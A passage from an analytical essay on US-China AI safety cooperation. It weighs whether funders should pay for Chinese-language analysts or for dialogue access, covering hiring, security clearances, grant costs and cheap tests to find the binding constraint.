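Tse explains how accurate information could reduce risk. Some Americans argue that safety rules are pointless because China doesn't care about safety. If they learned that China does regulate AI, they would lose one reason to race ahead without precautions. In the assurance game, they would raise their estimate of p, the chance that the other side cooperates.

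The same analysts can also give readers reasons to race. Chan told the House committee that Chinese laboratories were innovating and not merely copying American models. A legislator might conclude that the United States needs an agreement with such a capable rival, or that it needs tighter controls on chips. The China specialist Pottinger (2026) favored racing in his testimony to another House committee, *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party*.

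Sihao Huang, who researched Chinese industrial policy in Beijing and then worked on semiconductor policy at RAND, told 80,000 Hours that export controls had given the United States room to regulate AI without worrying that China was close behind. He also wanted the two countries to discuss risks and develop ways to verify commitments. Someone who accepts his analysis might support both stricter controls and more dialogue, and Chinese officials might see the controls as evidence that the dialogue was insincere. So the fourth premise holds for only some readers, and funders cannot choose who will read the work.

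### Doubling the analysts, then the channels

Suppose a donor doubled the number of Chinese-language analysts working on AI safety while official talks, private dialogues and personal relationships stayed the same. The new analysts could study draft standards, local policies and company white papers. Company documents are worth reading because Siddiqui and colleagues found 115 relevant quotations in just 13 Chinese ones. The analysts could also repeat the comparison of Chinese and American documents using current American policy and a proper measure of how consistently people label the passages. They would have little reason to retranslate major regulations, especially with good machine translation.

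Officials would have no more time to read, so some of the extra work would compete with existing work for their attention. The official dialogue would almost certainly have begun in September 2026 anyway, but its American participants might have been better prepared. They might have known, for instance, that a Chinese test for hazardous chemicals measured prohibited content rather than help with weapons.

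Doubling the number of channels without adding analysts, with 24 unofficial dialogues instead of twelve and a second set of official talks, would achieve little if the same experts repeated themselves at more meetings. A second Geneva meeting with the same mismatched delegations would probably have failed as the first did. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends delegations that pair senior officials with technical experts, and an agenda limited to shared technical risks. Doubling the channels would not bring about either change by itself.

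Some tasks, such as asking Beijing to hold AI talks, still require contact with Chinese officials and can't be done by adding translators. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a member of the Biden administration recalls that Beijing was initially unreceptive to American proposals for such talks. The topic eventually came up between the leaders, and Biden's national security adviser discussed it with the Chinese foreign minister. Beijing changed its position after it recognised that other countries expected the two powers to lead and that it had little to lose from talks. The speaker isn't sure whether the Americans "wore them down or won them over", and Beijing might have changed its mind anyway.

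In the earlier formulas, doubling the input with the 0.7 exponent raises output by 62%, while doubling the input with the 0.3 exponent raises it by 23%. Which input should have the larger exponent depends on the outcome.

More analysts would probably improve Western understanding of China more than additional channels would. The gain would be largest on details that nobody now follows and fairly small on national policies that several teams already cover. Meetings would still help, because a specialist can ask follow-up questions and find out whether a Chinese counterpart has thought about a safety problem or is reciting a slogan.

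More analysts would do little to influence Chinese policy. Tse says that Chinese AI safety experts follow European legislation and American safety research daily, so they don't need foreigners who read Chinese to explain it. More contact would probably have a larger effect, especially between scientists or regulators with similar jobs. But the history of China's safety association suggests that Chinese insiders would do most of the persuading.

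Neither more analysts nor more working-level contact between officials and technical experts would produce an agreement if the governments' leaders did not want one. Once leaders are willing, more contact would probably help more than more analysts, because only the participants can make concessions and explain their limits. Each negotiation would still need one or two people who could check the text in both languages. If twice as many talks relied on the same few people, their capacity to check texts could become the binding constraint on the quality of agreements.

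### Analysts who become interlocutors

The thought experiments treat analysts and channels as separate, but an analyst can become someone Chinese experts want to meet. If that happens often, a foundation does not have to choose between language skill and access, because funding analysts who know Chinese will eventually produce access too.

Sheehan is a good example. In Differentiated Understanding's *Matt Sheehan on China’s AI Policies* (2026), he recalls knowing almost nothing about China until he took a summer job in Beijing halfway through college. He later moved to Xi'an to teach English, studied Chinese and became a journalist, living in China from 2010 to 2016. He then helped the investor Kai-Fu Lee with a book on Chinese and American AI, and has focused on Chinese AI regulation since 2021. He also brings together American and Chinese policy experts to rank the risks of AI and discuss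 the results.

These exercises improved Sheehan's reading. In early 2024 the Chinese participants ranked the effect on jobs sixth out of seven risks. About a year later, some of the same people told him that opinion had changed. Two Chinese policy experts pointed to an episode in Wuhan, where a taxi company published a letter accusing driverless taxis of destroying livelihoods, and a driverless taxi hit a pedestrian a few days later. The episode was widely discussed online, but Sheehan had missed it. He began tracking the subject in state media and policy documents only after hearing about it from these contacts, whom his Chinese had helped him reach.

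Ng's career also combines the two. She studied international relations at the London School of Economics and Peking University, presented Concordia AI's research to foreign audiences, and joined the writing team for the international scientific report chaired by Yoshua Bengio. But she was already working in Beijing for Concordia AI, an intermediary, so either her analysis or its contacts may have earned her a place on the team. Dong Ting, who joined the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue through its working group on terminology, is a clearer example of careful work on language leading to a meeting.

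Huang's research in Beijing led instead to work on American semiconductor policy. Ding became a professor, and his newsletter bio mentions his translations and university post but no dialogue. Both may have influenced policy, and either may have attended private meetings, but their public careers don't support the idea that translation normally leads to a role in dialogue.

Looking only at Sheehan, Ng and Dong would exaggerate the odds of success, because people who tried the same route and failed do not get interviewed about it. Three successes would be a rate of 30% if ten people started as they did, but only 3% if a hundred did. A fairer test would list everyone who worked as a Chinese-language AI analyst in 2018 and count how many had joined a dialogue by 2026. Nobody seems to have published such a count, which would need the organisers' help because many participants never appear in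 public.

The route can also be slow. Sheehan moved to China in 2010 and began to specialise in AI in 2017, and the earliest risk-ranking exercise he describes took place in 2024. A funder who needs an introduction to a Chinese ministry next spring therefore has to choose between language skill and access, even if that choice would disappear over ten years. Analysis can also reduce access as well as increase it. Messingschlager notes that critical scholars often lose access to the places in China they study, and that the Mercator Institute for China Studies, one of Europe's main sources of research based on Chinese documents, faced Chinese sanctions.

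## What follows for hiring and grants

An analyst can take more than a decade to turn language skill into access, so an employer who needs help this year has to hire someone who already has the missing skill. A foundation has to decide whether to pay that person's salary or fund something else.

### Four kinds of hire

A Chinese-language analyst finds texts and works out what they mean. A bilingual convenor organises meetings and stays in touch with both sides between meetings. A senior scientist or former official gives other people a reason to attend and can work through interpreters. A technical expert can tell whether a proposed test or safeguard would work.

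| Hire | Time to build the skill | What can partly replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-language analyst | About 18 months of full-time study for conversation; several years for formal written Chinese and knowledge of institutions | Machine translation, with a contractor who checks key terms; Concordia AI's briefs |
| Bilingual convenor | The same study of spoken Chinese, then years of repeated contact | An intermediary, or a partner that already runs a dialogue |
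| Senior scientist or former official | Most of a career | Someone else of similar rank |
| Technical expert | Several years of research or engineering | A specialist borrowed from a university or company |

The language estimates come from 80,000 Hours' *Experience with an emerging power (especially China)* and its 2018 predecessor, *Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks*. At 2018 prices, a university course and living costs in Beijing or Shanghai come to between $27,000 and $31,000 for 18 months. That is cheap compared with a salary, but the money pays more for the spoken Chinese a convenor needs than for the reading ability an analyst needs.

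Software can easily replace the analyst's translation work, but not her judgement of how much authority a text carries. Rank is the hardest to replace, because a grant cannot give a promising graduate the standing of a former under secretary. But few organisations need a former official full-time. One who attends two rounds of talks a year and briefs old colleagues afterwards might cost a few weeks' pay.

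A senior visitor who relies on interpreters may not notice how his message sounds in Chinese. The 2018 guide gives examples from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. The movement's first Chinese name implied great self-sacrifice and resembled the name of a political ideology, which the government might dislike. One possible translation of "existential risk" was nearly the title of a computer game. A bilingual colleague could catch such problems in an afternoon, so an organisation may need her help only part-time.

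### What employers report that they lack

The 2018 guide supports both sides of the dispute. It reports that organisations in the effective altruism movement struggled to find people who knew about both China and the movement, and people with connections to relevant Chinese experts. 80,000 Hours called knowledge the main bottleneck for its near-term work on catastrophic risks, and wanted at least ten people in the movement who had spent three years or more studying the relevant topics or living in China.

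These employers wanted someone who knew China and whose reasoning they already trusted, which ruled out most of the people who read Chinese well. According to the guide, organisations find it hard to use the assessments of a China specialist who cannot "speak the language of effective altruism". An employer in this position could widen its search and spend three months teaching a good China specialist about AI risk.

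The current guide from 80,000 Hours describes Mandarin as helpful for analysts of Chinese AI at British and American think tanks, and networking as especially important in policy jobs. It warns that full-time translation jobs in AI safety may be hard to find and suggests contract work. A shortage of such jobs could mean employers already have enough translations, or that nobody has offered to pay for more. The guide's rough guess is that fewer than 1,000 people worked full-time on AI governance, and fewer than a tenth of them worked on coordination between China and the West.

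Job advertisements would be a useful check, but a single one proves little. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* includes a post as director of RAND's China research centre. The summary lists the duties as leading research, building partnerships and raising money, and does not mention Chinese language skills. But AI wrote the summary and may have omitted a language requirement. A director's duties also differ from a junior analyst's. At most, the advertisement suggests that RAND wants its director to have connections as well as knowledge.

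### Time in China and security clearances

Experience that makes someone welcome in Beijing can also make American security officials wary of them. Helen Toner of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cited by 80,000 Hours, has suggested that a long stay in China, or close and continuing contact with Chinese nationals, could make it harder to get a US security clearance. Convenors need that kind of contact to do their job. People have also told 80,000 Hours that even visiting China might exclude someone from certain Western government posts.

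In *America's China Talent Challenge* (2026), the US-China Education Trust, a Washington non-profit that promotes academic exchange, reports the same fear among students. Many believe that studying in China will prevent them from getting a clearance. Agencies that need people with experience of China have more trouble recruiting because candidates expect a refusal or a long wait. The report gives no figures for refusals, so the belief may be exaggerated, but students may still go elsewhere because of it.

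There is some evidence that the two credentials can go together. Dennis Wilder, a member of the group that wrote the report, studied Mandarin in Hong Kong and later became a senior CIA official for East Asia. But he studied when US-China relations were better, and in Hong Kong rather than Beijing. 80,000 Hours notes that the Boren Awards, which fund study abroad for future federal employees, list China as a preferred destination, but USCET reports that the programme has closed or suspended its awards for study in mainland China.

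The security concern has some basis. Chinese intelligence agents have approached American students in China and, in a few documented cases, recruited them. China also has its own restrictions, and more than six months of study abroad may disqualify a Chinese citizen from some police jobs.

Most employers can avoid the conflict by deciding whether a post needs a clearance. 80,000 Hours expects only a small fraction of jobs at the think tanks it recommends to require one. An organisation that wants to advise on the US government's classified tests of AI models may need someone with a clearance, while one that runs dialogues needs someone who can travel. An organisation could hire both, but the employee with the clearance would not be allowed to tell her colleague about the classified material she had read. Candidates who hope to enter government later should ask the relevant agency before moving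 to China. They should expect fewer difficulties after working there for a foreign newspaper than for an organisation with ties to the Chinese state.

### The supply of China specialists

USCET estimates that fewer than 2,000 Americans a year now study in China, down from 11,000 in 2019, and most are undergraduates on short programmes. It predicts a critical shortage of specialists with experience in China within a decade, as the current generation retires. Camp reports a separate, lower count in *Where Will the Next Generation of China Hands Come From?* Before leaving in January 2025, the US ambassador asked his staff to find out how many American students were in China. They contacted Chinese universities and arrived at 1,104.

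USCET's working group had eight members, mainly China scholars and former officials. Between September 2025 and January 2026 they consulted more than 50 organisations and individuals, including universities, companies, the FBI and China's education ministry, and most of the group travelled to Beijing. These consultations were a good way to learn why programmes had closed but a weaker way to measure a shortage, because the report includes no count of vacancies or existing specialists. The US embassy in Beijing paid for the work, and many members had built their careers on the expertise they recommended supporting.

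The reported causes are mostly about access. The US government suspended several scholarships, China refused some visas and tightened controls on research, and some American states restricted their universities' dealings with China. A few public universities banned orders of Chinese books and datasets. Students can still learn excellent Mandarin in Taiwan, as many now do, but they will not learn there which ministry officials in Beijing respond to calls.

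The decline matters less to an AI safety organisation hiring now. It may need only one or two people, and it can recruit Singaporeans, Europeans, Chinese emigrants, or Americans who learned the language at home. But in ten years it may find few Americans in their thirties who have lived in China and kept their contacts there.

### What different grants cost

Dialogues have the clearest published prices. Founders Pledge, a non-profit that advises entrepreneurs on giving, estimates in *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy* that a session usually costs between $100,000 and $300,000, including the venue and the briefings before and after. Its figures come from grants it made or advised on, so they are probably realistic.

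Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report* lists several newer grants, and Founders Pledge separately describes one to the Carnegie Endowment. The Packard Foundation has funded the scientists' dialogues, IDAIS, through its *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* grants, and Open Philanthropy has supported the Safe AI Forum, which runs the dialogues.

| Purpose | Recipient | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
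| US-China dialogues on AI and biosecurity, and on advanced AI | INHR | $200,000 (2025) | Founders Pledge |
| Planning a new US-China dialogue on very advanced AI | Institute for Security and Technology | $140,000 (2025) | Founders Pledge |
| Roundtables and briefings on the Brookings dialogue | Hoover Institution | $50,000 (2025) | Founders Pledge |
| Work on US-China AI risks, including Track 2 dialogues | Carnegie Endowment | $300,000 | Founders Pledge |
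| The scientists' dialogues | Safe AI Forum | $300,000 (2025); $150,000 (2026) | Packard Foundation |
| Work on AI policy | Safe AI Forum | $1,167,513 in two grants | Open Philanthropy |

Founders Pledge made or advised on a $100,000 grant to the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation also funded it. China Focus counts twelve rounds since 2019. At Founders Pledge's prices, these would have cost between $1.2 million and $3.6 million, though the online rounds during the pandemic must have been cheaper.

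Advocates of fellowships do not always make the cost per person clear. *America's China Expertise Gap as a Strategic Vulnerability* (2026), an opinion article in China-US Focus, proposes a federal programme for 1,000 people a year at $150 million to $200 million, or $150,000 to $200,000 each. Fellows would study the language, live in China and then work in public service. The article does not break down the cost, and a private foundation could not make graduates join the government.

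Translation can be much cheaper than supporting an intermediary, because a funder can commission one document or pay a contractor to check a machine translation. Support for an intermediary is harder to price, since one grant may cover research, introductions and meetings. It also carries political risks if the intermediary is Chinese.

If an analyst costs $150,000 a year and one useful relationship takes six dialogue sessions to build, the relationship costs between $600,000 and $1.8 million, or four to twelve years of the analyst's work. The break-even ratio was about 6.3 in the earlier example that favoured access, so the choice depends on what the sessions cost. A good dialogue may also produce several relationships at once, which would make access the better purchase.

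Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Program* claims that philanthropists give only $1 million to $4 million a year to unofficial diplomacy involving the United States, across all subjects. However, Founders Pledge's catastrophic risks fund still had about $7.5 million in December 2025, after receiving $8.3 million and granting $1.7 million that year. Much of the money had arrived late in the year and Founders Pledge planned to spend most of it soon, but a funder that still has money may be short of good projects or of staff to find them.

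### Why dialogues need money for several years

Participants seldom share their best ideas at first. Founders Pledge says Chinese participants may read prepared statements in the formal session and speak more frankly over drinks. It also suggests that participants may need to exchange information in the early stages before they can solve problems together. If funding ends after the first year, the dialogue may stop before it gets past prepared statements.

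An organiser with a twelve-month grant has to spend part of the year looking for the next one, and may leave for a more secure job and take her contacts with her. The Packard Foundation's two grants each lasted twelve months, and the second was half as large as the first. Other donors may have made up the difference, but an organiser funded one year at a time cannot promise a Chinese host a meeting in three years' time.

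Founders Pledge argues that comfortable hotels and business-class flights can be worth paying for because they attract senior people and give them time to talk privately. This is plausible for a retired minister on a long journey. But organisers and guests have a personal interest in this spending, so a funder should ask who would have declined a cheaper trip.

Results are hard to measure, partly because the most important one may be a rare event. In 2020, according to a former Pentagon policymaker whom Founders Pledge interviewed, Chinese officials feared that the United States was about to attack in the South China Sea. They passed on this fear through unofficial dialogues, and American military leaders then called their counterparts to reassure them. An evaluator reviewing those dialogues in 2019 would have found little to report. But the story depends on one anonymous source, and American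 intelligence agencies may have learned of the same fear by other means.

Statistical evidence doesn't establish whether unofficial talks work, either. Founders Pledge cites a study of conflict mediation by Tobias Böhmelt, in which combining official and unofficial talks was about 1.2 times as effective as official talks alone. But governments may be more willing to allow unofficial talks when a conflict is already close to settlement, which would produce the same pattern even if the unofficial talks had no effect. Founders Pledge, which funds such talks, calls this evidence weak.

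A three-year grant with annual reviews would be a reasonable compromise. Reviewers could check whether the same experts returned, whether both teams briefed officials, and whether anyone produced a draft that someone else used. These are signs that a dialogue is working, but a funder should not count them as reductions in risk.

### Foreign money for Chinese safety groups

If a large American foundation began paying Chinese universities and think tanks to promote AI safety, Chinese officials could easily see this as an attempt to slow their country's technology. They might then distrust both AI safety and the researchers who took the money. Governments have used such methods before, as when the KGB and the East German Stasi secretly funded Western peace movements.

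The Chinese recipients would suffer most of the harm from a mistake. A foundation can close its China programme and fund something else, but a researcher in Beijing may lose her influence permanently. 80,000 Hours warned in 2018 that blacklisting would be a nearly irreversible setback for an organisation.

Chinese law also restricts foreign funders and non-profits. According to the 2018 guide, foreign non-profits may not raise funds in China, and according to 80,000 Hours, often only Chinese citizens can fund charities, research and scholarships there. A law in force since 2017 places foreign non-profits under police supervision and requires them to register an office or work with a Chinese partner. Relevant American rules include the Entity List and the Logan Act of 1799, which makes some unauthorised negotiations with foreign governments a crime. Funders need legal advice in both countries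 before making commitments.

Founders Pledge recommends using funders from neutral countries or coalitions of funders, and starting meetings by asking whether the Chinese participants also think a problem is important. It presents dialogues as one of the few ways philanthropists can influence policy in closed societies without paying local organisations directly. That may be true, but a suspicious official in Beijing could quote the passage as proof that the dialogues are an influence campaign.

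Refusing all foreign money would also have a downside, since small grants might pay for research that neither companies nor ministries want. But the members of China's AI safety association include well-funded state institutions, so a lack of foreign money is unlikely to be their main problem. A foreign funder should usually pay only the foreign side's costs and let the Chinese host pay its own, unless the host asks for help and its lawyers approve. Publishing grants would also give critics less to discover.

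### Matching the grant to the shortage

If language skill is the binding constraint, a funder should first pay for contractors who can check important documents within days, and then for analysts at organisations that officials already consult. Fellowships make sense only if the funder expects the shortage to last, because a student who starts learning Chinese now will not be ready for this year's negotiations.

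When access is the constraint, the safest choice for a funder is usually to pay for more time in a dialogue that already has a host and regular participants, because a new series would have to compete for the same guests. The funder should also find out who is missing. One dialogue may need money to pay a former official, while another may need a company's permission to bring an engineer. If the right people already attend but nobody in government hears from them, spending $50,000 on briefings could achieve more than spending $200,000 on another session.

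Politics is harder for a foundation to change. During a freeze, a foundation can keep funding one or two existing dialogues, so that officials who lose their jobs after an election have somewhere to continue their work. It can also pay for drafts that negotiators could use later. Other grants can strengthen government capacity or build cooperation that does not depend on Beijing. In 2025 Founders Pledge spent $150,000 on a government placement in AI and biosecurity and $250,000 on talks among experts from the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which together make much of the equipment for advanced AI. Including Taiwan in the talks might annoy Beijing. A reserve fund is also useful, because leaders can reopen talks at a few weeks' notice.

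A funder who cannot tell whether language skill or access and trust is the binding constraint should avoid large commitments that are hard to reverse. The funder could, for example, hire an analyst for two years, give her a travel budget and arrange for her to work on the texts of an existing dialogue. If officials use her reports but she never gets a meeting, or she gets meetings but officials don't use her reports, the funder has learned something about the constraint.

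It may also be worth paying to find out which constraint is binding before making a grant. Suppose a grant is worth 10 if it addresses the binding constraint and 2 if it does not, and the funder thinks two constraints are equally likely. Choosing at random gives an average value of 6. A test that identifies the right constraint three times out of four raises the average to 8. If results are proportional to spending, the funder could spend up to a quarter of its budget on the test and still do no worse than by choosing at random. The tests below should cost far less than that.

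### Cheap tests

| Test | Result that would be informative | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to fill posts | Posts that require Chinese stay open much longer than similar posts at the same pay | The employer may also demand rare knowledge of AI safety |
| Reports that officials request | Officials ask for more analysis than the analysts can supply | Officials may request reports and ignore them, or may not know whom to ask |
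| Invitations declined for lack of a suitable person | Organisations turn down meetings because nobody has the rank, technical knowledge or Chinese | "No suitable person" may be a polite excuse |
| Dialogues stopped for lack of money | Willing teams on both sides cancel rounds that they could not fund | Organisers have a reason to blame money when they apply for it |

The field is small enough for one researcher to interview most of the main employers and organisers in a couple of months. She should ask for records from the past two years, because people who already favour dialogues or translation will remember the examples that suit them. For a job, she would want the dates the employer advertised and filled it, the salary, and the reasons for rejecting the leading candidates, and for a cancelled meeting, the cancellation email.

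The reasons an organisation turns down invitations often matter more than the number it turns down. Suppose it turned down five in a year. If it lacked an engineer on four occasions and a Chinese speaker on one, hiring a translator or a retired ambassador would not have filled most of the gaps. If the Chinese ministry withdrew permission each time, more money for the organiser would not have saved the meetings.

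The funder should also write down beforehand what result would change its mind. For example, it might decide to pay for two more analysts if Chinese-language posts take more than twice as long to fill as comparable ones and officials have requested at least ten reports that nobody had time to write. These thresholds are arbitrary, but without them the funder could read almost any result as support for the grant it already wanted to make.
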